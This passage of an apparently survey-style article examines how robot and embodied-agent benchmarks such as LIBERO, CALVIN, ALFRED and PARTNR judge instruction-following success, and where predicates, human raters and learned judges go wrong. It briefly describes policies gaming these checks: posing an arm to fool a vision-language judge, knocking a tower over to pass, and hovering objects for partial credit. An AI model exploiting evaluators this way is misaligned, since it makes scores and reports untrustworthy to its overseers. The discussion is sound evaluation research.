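| | Agent A (*a* = 0) | Agent B (*a* = 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes the agent really completes | 800 | 750 |
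| Correct acceptances | 720 | 675 |
| Episodes the agent doesn't complete | 200 | 250 |
| False acceptances | 0 | 75 |
| Measured success | 72% | 75% |

Agent A follows more instructions but scores lower. Agent B's score equals its true success rate only because its 75 false acceptances cancel its 75 false rejections.

This reversal requires the error rates to differ between agents. If *a* and *b* are the same for both, the formula becomes *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*p*, which rises with *p* as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. The better agent then still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. With *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.10, a true difference of 10 percentage points becomes a measured difference of 8.5 points.

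A check's error rate does differ between real agents, because they fail in different ways. If Song and colleagues' repaired checks for RoboTwin are right, the original checks accepted about 8% of π₀.₅'s failures but about 31% of LingBot-VA's. The ranking stayed the same because the policies' true success rates were far enough apart.

Even with *a* = *b* = 0, the score would only show how often the agent did the right thing.

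### A policy that gets a number instead of a sentence

LIBERO, the set of robot-arm tasks that several newer benchmarks build on, shows how little language a right verdict may require. Its standard test has four suites of ten tasks:

- In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot always has to put a bowl in the same place, and the tasks differ in where the bowl starts.
- In LIBERO-Object, the robot puts a different grocery item in a basket in each task.
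- In LIBERO-Goal, the scene stays the same and the goal changes.
- LIBERO-Long has longer tasks with varied objects, layouts and goals.

The test repeats the training tasks almost exactly. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that only the objects' starting positions change slightly, while the instruction, objects, background and success predicate stay the same. A policy is therefore never tested on a new sentence. It only has to tell ten familiar sentences apart, and any ten distinct signals would work just as well. Someone who knew no English could learn to respond correctly by memorizing how each sentence sounds.

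*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* tested this with a language-free probe, a policy that never reads the instruction as text. The probe has about 0.09 billion parameters, compared with 7 billion for the robot policy OpenVLA. One network processes camera images, and a small one outputs movements. Instead of the instruction, the probe receives a task number and uses it to look up a list of values. These values start out random and change during training, so they contain nothing learned from text.

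The same method works for CALVIN, where several sentences describe each of the 34 tasks. The probe gets the task's number instead of a sentence. CALVIN's test sentences are worded differently from its training sentences, so an ordinary policy has to match new wording to a familiar task, and the probe skips this step. But the test sentences come from a fixed public list, so a table could convert each one to its task number.

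The table compares the probe's scores with the best published scores and with those of an earlier, widely cited policy. LIBERO scores are success rates, and CALVIN scores are the average number of instructions completed out of five.

| Test | Probe | Best published score | Earlier policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 99.0% | 99.8% | 84.7% |
| LIBERO-Object | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.4% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.8% | 99.5% | 79.2% |
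| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 98.8% | 53.7% |
| CALVIN, trained and tested in D | 3.12 | 4.52 | 2.83 |
| CALVIN, trained in A, B and C, tested in D | 3.24 | 4.78 | 2.48 |
| CALVIN, trained in all four, tested in D | 3.87 | 4.80 | 4.09 |

On three of LIBERO's four suites, the probe came within one percentage point of the best score. Each suite has 500 test episodes, so the difference on LIBERO-Spatial is four episodes.

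The probe's reported scores are somewhat inflated. The researchers saved several versions of it during training and reported whichever did best on the test itself, because LIBERO has no separate episodes for choosing between them. The final versions averaged 95.1% across the four suites, compared with 97.6% for the best ones, with the largest drops on LIBERO-Goal (to 94.8%) and LIBERO-Long (to 88.0%). Choosing the best version this way would be unfair when comparing methods, but the researchers wanted to find out whether any policy without language could reach such a score.

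On CALVIN, the probe did better than some well-known policies but much worse than the best. If every instruction in a chain were equally likely to succeed, the probe's score of 3.24 would mean completing about 86% of instructions, and the best policy's 4.78 about 98.5%. The best policies also differ from the probe in size, training and many other ways, so this gap doesn't show how much reading the instructions helps.

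The probe scored lower when trained in scene D, the test scene, than when trained in the other three scenes. The paper traces this weakness to CALVIN's automatic labeling, which produces clips that begin partway through a movement. A clip labeled as lifting a block, for example, may start with the gripper already above the block, so a policy that learns only from labeled clips may never see how to get there.

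The paper concludes only that a high score on LIBERO isn't enough to show general skill at handling objects, because a policy without that skill can reach the same score. It doesn't conclude that other high-scoring policies lack the skill. It compares them to people who pass a written driving test that someone could also pass by memorizing the answers. Most of these people may drive well, but passing the test doesn't show that they can.

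The probe did much worse on two benchmarks with more varied scenes. It scored 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best policy scored 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best scored 79.2%. These results don't show that either benchmark requires language, because the probe didn't need language to identify the task. It still received the task number on RoboTwin, and the researchers trained a separate copy for each task on RoboCasa. Its failures came from errors in perception or movement.

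### Blocks in new places

The same paper also tested whether CALVIN's policies had adapted to details of the test that have nothing to do with words. In CALVIN's training data, the blocks can start anywhere within a certain range. The official test in scene D always uses the same few starting poses. The researchers drew new poses from the training range and kept everything else the same, including the instructions:

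| Policy | Average completed, official poses | Average completed, new poses | All five completed, official poses | All five completed, new poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 4.17 | 3.14 | 70.9% | 45.9% |
| GR-1 | 3.24 | 2.50 | 43.1% | 29.6% |
| RoboFlamingo | 2.37 | 1.87 | 20.9% | 14.5% |

Replacing the official chains of instructions with new ones from the same program changed the average scores by at most 0.11. The policies had therefore not adapted to the official chains, but they did depend on where the blocks usually start. A failure on CALVIN may have more to do with the position of a block than with the instruction.

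### When the scene gives the task away

The probe received a task number, but some policies do well with only what they can see. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested three policies on LIBERO with the instruction removed. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a version of π₀ with an added technique, Residual Affordance Steering, and replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something".

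| Policy | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA | none | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π₀.₅ | none | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π₀ | none | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |
| π₀ with the added technique | generic | 79.0% | 96.2% | 5.4% | 69.4% |

With their normal instructions, the first three policies score between 85% and 99% on every suite. OpenVLA-OFT scores almost as well on LIBERO-Object without the instruction, because each task has its own arrangement of objects, which shows which item the robot should pick up. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so a policy without instructions can only guess, and one that always does the same task will be right one time in ten.

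A large drop in score without the instruction doesn't prove that the policy understood it, either. Without instructions, π₀ fell to 26.8% on LIBERO-Object, even though the scene alone is enough for OpenVLA-OFT. A blank instruction is unlike anything in the usual training data and may disrupt the policy.

The target objects in LIBERO-Object also vary less in starting position than its designers intended, which makes the benchmark easier. In *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, Allada, Bhatia and colleagues compared the starting positions specified in the task files with those in the official test. The files specify that the target object can start anywhere in a square 5 centimeters across, but in six of the ten tasks it starts at the same point in all 50 test states. Across the ten tasks, the targets cluster around only two places on the table.

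Allada and colleagues wrote a controller that looks up the target's average position by task number and reaches for it, without using an instruction or a camera image. On one task, it succeeded in 25 of 30 attempts. When they spread the starting positions over the whole square, it succeeded in 10 of 30. It succeeded in all 30 when given the true position, so the new positions weren't harder to reach. They tested only one task this way, and the result doesn't show that trained policies use this shortcut.

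### Rewording an instruction or changing the task

A researcher can change an instruction by rewording the request or by asking for a different task. A policy that ignores the words does equally well under any rewording, so only a change of task can expose it.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and wording. Rewritten instructions lowered success rates by 25 percentage points on average, the second smallest drop of the seven. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1% to 81.5%, and π₀'s from 94.2% to 61.0%.

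To find out whether the policies could handle new wording or weren't using the wording at all, Fei and colleagues changed the task. For example, they replaced "pick up the alphabet soup" with "pick up the tomato sauce" in a scene that contained both, and changed the success predicate to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to go for the original object.

Newer policies do better on the reworded instructions in LIBERO-Plus. *ΔWAM* (October 2026) reports 91.2% on them and 98.2% on the original LIBERO. But a policy that ignores language could score just as well on the reworded instructions, so the improvement isn't evidence of understanding.

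Zhou and colleagues replaced instructions with random letters. In their example, the policy moved almost exactly as it had when told to put the salad dressing in the basket. In another test, a policy could follow separate instructions to put a bowl on the stove and to turn the stove on, but consistently failed when one instruction combined the two. A policy that treats each familiar sentence as a signal for a familiar movement would fail in the same way, though the combined task is also longer and harder to carry out.

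LIBERO-CF, the benchmark that Fang and colleagues introduced in February 2026, consists entirely of changed tasks. It has 50 new instructions for LIBERO's scenes, all of them possible to carry out. Some name objects that were only part of the background in training, and others name objects that are new to the policy. The benchmark records whether the gripper touched the object named in the instruction, whether the robot completed the new task, and whether it did the old one instead:

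| Policy | Touched the named object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π₀ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

A robot that understood a new instruction might still fail because it had never practiced the movement, but that wouldn't explain why it so often completed the old task. In one of the four suites, Fang and colleagues also removed the object that the old task required, and the policies' average success on the new instructions doubled from 20% to 40%. The policies could already do some of the new tasks, but the familiar object had led them to do the old ones instead. The 60% of attempts that still failed may reflect a lack of practice as much as a lack of understanding.

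The words did have some influence on the robot's movements. Fang and colleagues computed one action with the instruction and one without it, and then exaggerated the difference:

action = action without words + *ω* × (action with words − action without words)

Setting *ω* = 1 gives the policy's normal action, and larger values give the instruction more weight. With a separate network producing the action without the instruction, this method raised π₀.₅'s success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%. No value of *ω* could have helped if the actions with and without the instruction had always been the same.

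### The same policy, obedient in one suite and not in another

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, ran a larger test of this kind. They kept the starting state of one LIBERO task, gave the robot the instruction for another task that was possible in the same scene, and checked the success predicates of all the tasks to see which task it had done. The policy already knew the tasks it was instructed to do, so lack of practice is a less likely explanation for failure.

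On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction in 97% of episodes, and a paraphrase gave the same result. With only the main words of the sentence, it succeeded in 74%. With gibberish or a blank instruction, it succeeded in 10 to 13%, because the policy defaulted to one task, such as turning on the stove.

On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in at most 1% of episodes and did the scene's usual task in 97 to 100%. Yet in Fang and colleagues' tests, its ordinary scores on the two suites were almost identical, at 97.9% and 98.4%. From those scores alone, a reader couldn't tell that the instructions determined what the robot did in one suite and had almost no effect in the other.

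The result on LIBERO-Goal is evidence that the policy used the instructions, and its success with paraphrases suggests that it did more than match memorized sentences to tasks. But it only had to choose among ten familiar tasks, which requires much less than understanding every sentence that could be made from the same words.

π₀.₅ behaved differently. On LIBERO-Goal it also followed 97% of the swapped instructions. On LIBERO-Object, it did the instructed task in 28% of episodes, the usual task in 30% and neither in 42%. It hadn't learned to ignore the words completely, but when the words and the scene disagreed, it often failed at both tasks.

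Xie and Alanwar then tried to create a shortcut. They trained a policy on LIBERO-Goal with a colored square in the corner of every image, using a different color for each task. The color alone identified the task, so the policy could have learned to ignore the instruction. But when the square and the instruction disagreed, the policy followed the instruction 92% of the time, compared with 93% for a policy trained without squares. They suggest that the original model could already use text, so it didn't need to learn to use the squares. A policy therefore won't necessarily take a shortcut that a benchmark permits.

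### ALFRED and BabyAI without language

Researchers tested ALFRED without language when they introduced it in 2019. Shridhar and colleagues trained versions of a simple neural network with different parts of its input missing:

| What the agent received | Tasks, familiar rooms | Goal conditions, familiar rooms | Tasks, new rooms | Goal conditions, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, goal sentence and step-by-step instructions | 2.1% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
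| Images and step-by-step instructions | 2.7% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Images and goal sentence | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| Images only | 0.2% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Language only | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 6.6% |

Shridhar and colleagues concluded that ALFRED's tasks require both images and language. In familiar rooms, the complete agent finished about 32 of 1,533 tasks, compared with about three for the agent without language. In new rooms, every version had too few successes to compare them usefully. Partial credit is more informative there, and the agent without language met 6.6% of goal conditions, nearly as many as the complete agent, by handling objects it recognized from training.

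ALFRED also reports tests of single steps, in which the program replayed the demonstration up to a certain point and then let the agent take over. In familiar rooms, the agent without language scored 87% on heating and 89% on cooling, slightly better than the agent with language. An agent holding a potato in front of a microwave can work out the next step without instructions. Language mattered more for finding the way to the next object, where the agent scored 28% without it and 49% with it.

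ALFRED is harder than LIBERO to solve by looking up sentences in a table, because people wrote its test directives separately from those in the training data. An agent has to work out the object, the destination and the type of task from wording it hasn't seen. It may not need to understand more than that, because the success check depends only on those parameters.

BabyAI's levels differ in how much language the agent needs to understand. The simplest, GoToObj, has a single room with one object, and the instruction is to go to that object. An agent that walks up to whatever it sees will always succeed. In GoToRedBall, the room contains other objects, but the instruction never changes, so the agent can learn to look for the red ball from the reward alone. A perfect score on either level shows that the agent can find and approach an object, but not that it understood the instruction.

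Agents can also succeed on some harder levels without reading the instruction. Facing the wrong object has no penalty except lost time, so an agent given a "go to" instruction could visit the objects in the room one by one until it reached a correct one. This would lower its average reward but not its success rate, as long as it finished in time. The strategy works much less well for "put the red ball next to the blue box", because a room has many more pairs of objects than single objects.

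### Low scores don't show misunderstanding

An agent can also understand an instruction and fail to carry it out. *MESA*, by Wilcox, Chang and colleagues, introduces a robot benchmark that measures understanding and execution separately. Every scene contains several objects and destinations that appear together in other tasks, so the robot can't tell from the scene alone what to do. After a failure, the program checks whether the robot completed one of those other tasks. If a robot told to put the orange in the basket puts the apple there instead, it has handled the objects well but followed the wrong instruction.

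The best of the seven methods tested succeeded in 52% of episodes on average, and in 26% when the target was a new kind of object. A separate measure of language following showed that policies often understood the instruction but couldn't complete the movement. The rate of understanding may therefore be higher than the 52% success rate, whereas on LIBERO-Object it may be close to zero despite a success rate of 98%.

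### Current scores

On BabyAI's hardest level, the improved agent from 2020 scored 90.4%.

Recent work on ALFRED often uses the *EmbodiedBench* version, which uses high-level commands. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Singhi, Bialas and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success rate on this version from 44% to 49% by having a second model choose among several possible actions at each step. Their result isn't comparable with the 91% that human players scored on the original ALFRED, because those players controlled every movement themselves.

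As of June 2026, the best published CALVIN scores are the ones compared with the probe's above, which range from 4.52 to 4.80 out of 5. They exclude policies further trained with reinforcement learning. If every instruction in a chain is equally likely to succeed, a score of 4.80 means the policy passed the check on about 98.6% of the instructions it received. False rejections can therefore have affected at most 1.4% of that policy's attempts. They could be more common for agents that didn't learn from clips labeled by the same detector.

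## Do human judges, learned judges or richer checks do better?

A designer who doesn't trust a short success predicate can have people watch the episodes, train a neural network to judge them, or write a longer program that tests more conditions. All three can correct some of the predicate's errors, but each also introduces new ones.

### People who watch the episodes

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared human ratings with automatic measures. The agents act in the Playhouse, a set of simulated rooms with furniture and movable objects. A person called the setter gives the agent an instruction or asks it a question. Setters choose their own requests, so nobody can write a success predicate for each one in advance.

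In the most realistic test, people play the setter, giving the agent instructions in real time and judging how it did. This comes closest to the speaker's own judgment, but it takes about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours. People also tend to give weaker agents somewhat easier instructions, which makes scores harder to compare.

Abramson and colleagues therefore built a cheaper test, the Standardised Test Suite:

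1. They chose 160 scenarios from recordings of two people playing together, ten in each of 16 categories.
2. The simulator replays a recording up to a chosen moment, such as just after the instruction.
3. The agent takes over and acts for a fixed time. It does this ten times per scenario, which gives 1,600 videos.
4. Raters watch the videos and mark the moment when the agent first succeeds or fails.

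In one failure, the agent was told to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow" but picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it.

The researchers then ranked their agents by several measures and compared each ranking with the one from live play. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation:

| Measure | Rank correlation with live play |
|---|---|
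| Raters watching the test suite's videos | 0.81 |
| Scripted tasks with programmed success checks | 0.64 |
| How well the agent predicts the actions people took | 0.46 |

Both the judges and the instructions contribute to the gap between 0.81 and 0.64. Researchers wrote the scripted tasks, whereas the test suite uses requests that people made while playing, so its instructions are closer to those in live play. But the programmed checks did cause trouble. For lifting, for example, someone had to decide how high counts as lifted and whether that height should depend on the object.

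Live play would take about 30 hours of human time per agent, and rating videos takes less than a sixth of that. A laboratory can use video ratings to compare finished agents, but they take too much human time to supply the rewards for reinforcement learning.

People also make mistakes. On reference episodes with known answers, the raters reached a balanced accuracy of nearly 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so guessing scores 50%. Raters also disagree with each other, whereas a success predicate always gives the same verdict on the same episode. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, will agree on 82% of episodes. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged 931 recordings of agents operating phones, and pairs who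 judged the same recording agreed 88.4% of the time.

Human players averaged only about 73% on DeepMind's scenarios, although experts could get close to 100%. To find out why, Abramson and colleagues reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 59 of them the player was at fault, most often by not trying at all. The other 41 came from the rating:

- In 11 cases, the rater simply marked a success as a failure.
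- In 15, the rater was too strict, for example about a player who had typed something unnecessary in the chat.
- In 15, the right answer was unclear, for example because people disagreed about whether an object was pink or off-white.

If those 100 attempts are typical, about 11% of all human attempts failed because of the rating. But some of the strict verdicts are not clearly wrong. For example, raters rejected shapes built from potted plants if the plants were lying on their sides. Two setters could disagree about whether such a shape counts, just as the parent and the tea drinker could disagree about the cup on the table.

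Human raters also follow the timing rule researchers give them. Here they had to mark the first success, so an agent that lifts a ball and immediately drops it would still pass, as it would in CALVIN.

### AGILE, a judge learned from examples

A learned judge can give verdicts quickly enough for training. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) introduced an early system of this kind, AGILE, in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*. They wanted to train agents on instructions such as "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which many arrangements satisfy because the shape can vary in position and orientation and the other blocks can lie anywhere. Collecting examples of correct arrangements may be easier than writing a predicate that covers them all.

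AGILE trains two networks together in a grid of five by five squares. One is the policy. The other, the reward model, receives an instruction *c* and an image of the grid *s*, and outputs *D*(*c*, *s*), its estimate of the probability that *s* satisfies *c*. Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy attempts an instruction, and the program stores every state it reaches.
2. The policy receives a reward of 1 for each state where *D*(*c*, *s*) is above 0.5, and 0 for the others.
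3. The reward model learns to tell correct examples from the policy's attempts. The correct examples come from a fixed collection of instructions, each paired with a state that satisfies it.

In the third step, the reward model's penalty is −log *D* for a correct example and −log(1 − *D*) for one of the policy's states. If *D* = 0.9, the penalty is 0.11 for a correct example and 2.30 for one of the policy's states. Training therefore raises *D* for correct examples and lowers it for the policy's states.

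Treating every attempt as a failure works while the policy is bad. As the policy improves, more of its states satisfy the instruction, and the reward model learns to reject correct behavior. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore ranked the attempts by *D* and discarded the highest, which were the most likely to be successes. Discarding the top 75% worked best. When they kept more, the policy learned faster at first but got worse after 100 to 200 million steps.

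The rule may also discard examples that would have corrected the reward model's mistakes. If the policy finds a wrong state that the reward model misclassifies as correct, that state gets a high *D* too.

In the main experiment, AGILE learned 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle above a blue square. Its policy succeeded 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the best policy trained on a programmed check. It did equally well on instructions held back from training. The reward model's verdicts matched the programmed check up to 99.5% of the time. Early in training, though, its false acceptance rate was 20 to 50%, while its false rejection rate stayed below 3%. The researchers suspect that the false acceptances helped, because they gave the policy some reward before it could complete a task.

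These figures measure agreement with a program, not with a speaker. Bahdanau and colleagues chose, arbitrarily by their own account, to define "above" as in the square immediately above. The reward model learned this rule from examples that followed it. A learned judge can therefore make the same false rejections as a hand-written predicate.

In a second experiment, the policy had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a line or a circle. The researchers wrote no predicate for this task and judged 200 final states by eye. The policy built the right shape in 58% of them. It succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks, but only 24% when four blocks of another color were also on the grid. The 58% measures the policy, not the reward model, since a policy can fail to build a shape that the reward model would correctly accept.

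Training required many examples. With 8,000, the policy for spatial relations reached about 60%, and the best results took around 130,000, or more than 100 per instruction.

### Vision-language models as judges

Newer judges start from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. The judge receives the instruction and some frames from a video of the attempt, and predicts whether the robot succeeded. It doesn't need the simulator state, so it can also judge attempts by real robots and attempts at instructions that nobody has written a predicate for.

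*Guardian* (2025) reports both kinds of error for a judge of this type. It accepted 91% of successful attempts and rejected 76% of failed ones, so its false rejection rate was 9% and its false acceptance rate 24%. It caught 96% of failures in which the robot made no progress and 85% of those in which it handled the wrong object. If the same error rates applied to every policy, these would be the measured scores:

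| True success rate | Score from a judge with these error rates |
|---|---|
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 84% |

A weak policy gains the most from a lenient judge because it produces more failures for the judge to accept, so a single figure for the judge's accuracy isn't enough. *OSReward* (2026) tests 27 vision-language models as judges of computer tasks and reports separately how often each is too strict and how often too lenient.

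More recent judges can be much more accurate on familiar robots. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, trained a 27-billion-parameter model on 52,598 recorded episodes. It judges an attempt from ten frames, plus the final frames from any other cameras. On 268 new episodes from the same model of robot, its balanced accuracy was 95.2%, higher than that of DeepMind's human raters, although they judged a different task. Chen released the model, so different laboratories can use the same judge.

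RoboJev did less well on robots and laboratories that weren't in the training data. Given a randomly chosen success and a randomly chosen failure, it rated the success higher 89% of the time. The model it started from did so 90% of the time, so the special training didn't help there.

*FailBench* (2026) found the same weakness in a wider collection of 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 real-world and two simulated. Judges trained specially to detect robot failures scored below every general-purpose model except the smallest. Five of these judges could be compared with the models they were built on, and all five did worse.

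The judges in *FailBench* were reliable when the video showed which object had moved. They did little better than guessing when success depended on whether two things had touched, and none had a balanced accuracy above 60% on assembly tasks with a lot of contact. By the formula for a score with wrong verdicts, a judge with 60% balanced accuracy shrinks a true difference of 10 percentage points between two policies to 2. Simulator checks can detect touching directly, because contacts are part of the simulator state.

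Misleading views cause other errors. *WindowsWorld* (2026) compared a vision-language judge with two people on 100 computer tasks. The judge's final judgments agreed closely with theirs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 out of 1. But it wrongly accepted some attempts when another window hid the true result, much as a robot's arm can hide a block from a camera, and wrongly rejected some when the result had been on the screen only briefly.

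A policy trained on such a judge's verdicts could learn to produce the misleading view. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) built a small test of this problem for the task of opening a faucet. Ten of its images show a success. In ten others, the arm is almost exactly where it would be after a success, but the faucet is untouched. A judge that relies mostly on the arm's position would reward a robot for reaching that position without opening the faucet. Accuracy improved substantially when the judge was also given the first and last images of a correct demonstration, since it could then compare the faucet before and after.

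AGILE is partly protected against this because its reward model keeps training on the policy's latest attempts. A judge that stays fixed during training misjudges the same behavior every time the policy repeats it.

### A check with order built in

Programmers can also keep using the simulator state to judge success, but test more of it. The benchmark *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) has 100,000 instructions for a robot and a person who share the work in a simulated house. Each instruction has its own evaluation function, which checks every state in the episode instead of only the last.

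In one task, the toys go in the toy box, and the instruction continues, "After that, set the plants on the shelf next to each other." Slightly simplified, its evaluation function is:

```
propositions
  0  is_inside(toy_fire_truck, toy_box)
  1  is_inside(toy_food, toy_box)
  2  is_on_top(plant_0, shelf_0 or shelf_1)
  3  is_on_top(plant_1, shelf_0 or shelf_1)
  4  is_next_to(plant_0, plant_1)

dependency
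  test 4 only while 2 and 3 are true

constraints
  0 and 1 must come true before 2, 3 and 4
  0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 must be true at the end
```

Lines 0 and 1 require both toys to be in the box. To decide whether a toy is inside, the program draws straight lines from it in opposite directions and tests whether they hit the box.

Lines 2 and 3 require each plant to be on a shelf. The room has two shelves and the instruction doesn't specify which to use, so the function accepts either. ALFRED's check for "Put a watch on a table" didn't allow such a choice. A plant counts as on a shelf if a line straight down from any corner of the box around it hits the shelf. As Chang and colleagues describe it, the test doesn't require contact, so a plant held above the shelf might pass.

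Line 4 requires the plants to be at about the same height and no more than 50 centimeters apart. The dependency stops the program from giving credit for this while the plants are still together somewhere else, such as on the floor.

The first constraint enforces "after that". If the plants reach the shelf before the toys are in the box, the task fails permanently, whereas BabyAI's early verifier would only withhold credit. The last constraint requires all five results to still hold at the end. PARTNR leaves a line out of this constraint when a later part of the instruction undoes its result, for example when a cup goes to the sink and then back to the table.

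The function still doesn't require both plants to be on the same shelf, so if the two shelves stand side by side, one plant on each could pass. PARTNR has a constraint that would fix this by requiring two lines of the function to use the same shelf. None of its constraints can forbid something throughout an episode, which an instruction such as "without opening the red door" would need.

### How accurate are the functions?

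A language model wrote most of PARTNR's evaluation functions. On its own, it got only about 50% of them right. Chang and colleagues then corrected 1,000 by hand and showed the model the most relevant one each time it wrote a new function, which raised its accuracy to 92%. To measure this, people inspected 100 tasks of each type:

| Type of task | Correct instructions | Correct evaluation functions |
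|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 89% | 97% |
| Spatial, such as "next to each other" | 87% | 85% |
| Temporal, such as "after that" | 91% | 93% |
| Includes an action that only the person can do | 93% | 91% |

About 83% of tasks had both a sound instruction and a correct function. Some functions were too strict. For "Move the electronic cable to the bedroom", one function required the cable to be on the bed, so it would reject a cable on the bedroom floor. Other functions were too lenient and would accept steps in any order, even when the instruction specified one.

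People also corrected every task in the sets used for testing and then tried to complete the tasks in the simulator. Chang and colleagues removed any task that nobody could complete in six tries. This removes evaluation functions that reject everything, but not those that accept too much, because they are easy to pass. The 93% success rate that people reached on PARTNR is therefore weak evidence about false acceptances.

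Such functions take more work to write and check than a short predicate, though good tools help. In a study with 22 participants, those who saw the task and its function as a drawing instead of text checked the function 2.6 times as fast and were 8% more accurate. Once a function has been written and checked, each verdict takes almost no further work and is the same every time.

People can also audit a program's verdicts afterward. In *ROAM-Bench* (2026), agents explore 27 environments to answer questions or reach goals, and a program checks two conditions besides whether the result is correct. Human evaluators checked 200 episodes and agreed with the program 97.4% of the time on one condition and 93.3% on the other.

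### More than one bit

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 120 tabletop tasks for a simulated robot arm, records partial progress as well as whether the robot succeeds at the whole task. It divides each task into subtasks and each subtask into events. To put an apple on a plate, the robot has to grasp the apple, hold it over the plate, release it and leave it in the right place. If all events count equally, a robot that completes all four events for one of two objects and only grasps the other scores (1 + 1/4)/2, or about 0.63.

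On the hardest tasks, the robot policy π₀.₅ succeeded in 13.5% of episodes but had an average score of 0.44. Its failed episodes averaged 0.35, so it often completed part of the task. Using this score as a reward would be risky, however, because a policy could earn half the points for an object by holding it over the plate without letting go.

RoboLab also records when the robot grasps the wrong object, drops something or hits something with its gripper. In one episode, the robot first put an orange in the bin, although the task didn't call for it. The episode still counts as a success, but a reader of the log can see the mistake and decide whether it matters.

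A more detailed check doesn't settle what an instruction means. RoboLab has precise and vague wordings for the same task, and π₀.₅'s success rate fell from 28.0% with the standard wording to 15.3% with the vague one. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of weak understanding. But a vague instruction may have more reasonable readings while the check stays the same, so some of the extra failures could be reasonable responses that the check wrongly rejected.

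RoboLab can also generate new tasks with a language model. Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 check whether the instructions matched the success conditions in 812 tasks it had generated. It found a full match in 76%, a partial match in 23% and a mismatch in about 1%. Among tasks that depended on color, only 57% matched fully. Because o1 was checking its own tasks, it may have missed errors caused by its own misunderstandings. The researchers advise users to review generated tasks themselves.

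The paper tests the whole benchmark by comparing its ranking of four policies with the ranking from RoboArena, which uses real robots. The two rankings were identical, though unrelated rankings of four policies would match one time in 24. The paper also concedes that its subtasks don't work for open-ended requests such as "clean up all the laundry", which a person has to judge.

### One instruction, four verdicts

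In CALVIN, a robot told to "go to the tower of blocks and take off the top one" can pass by knocking the tower over.

A richer check for a tower of two blocks could require three things: the gripper holds the top block before that block leaves the bottom one, the bottom block ends within 2 centimeters of where it started, and the blocks are apart at the end. These are the verdicts one would expect on four attempts:

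| What the robot does | CALVIN | Human rater | Vision-language judge | Richer check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts off the top block and sets it on the table | success | success | success | success |
| Knocks the whole tower over | success | failure | failure | failure |
| Pushes the top block off with closed fingers | success | raters may disagree | uncertain | failure |
| Lifts the top block, then puts it back | success | depends on the rater's instructions | depends on the frames | failure |

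A human rater avoids the false acceptance in the second row, but some human verdicts will be careless or too strict, and two raters may disagree about the same video.

A vision-language judge should also notice that both blocks have moved. But if the robot knocks only the top block onto the table, the same block has moved as in a correct attempt. The judge then has to work out whether the gripper was holding the block, and such models judge this kind of contact badly. It may accept the fall or reject a proper lift that the arm partly hides.

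The richer check gets both of these cases right every time, but it adds a false rejection in the third row, where a gentle push may satisfy a speaker who only wants the top block off the tower. The check would also fail a robot that lifts the top block properly but nudges the bottom one 3 centimeters. A policy trained on it could learn to grip the top block, lift it clear and fling it across the room, since no condition restricts where the block ends up.
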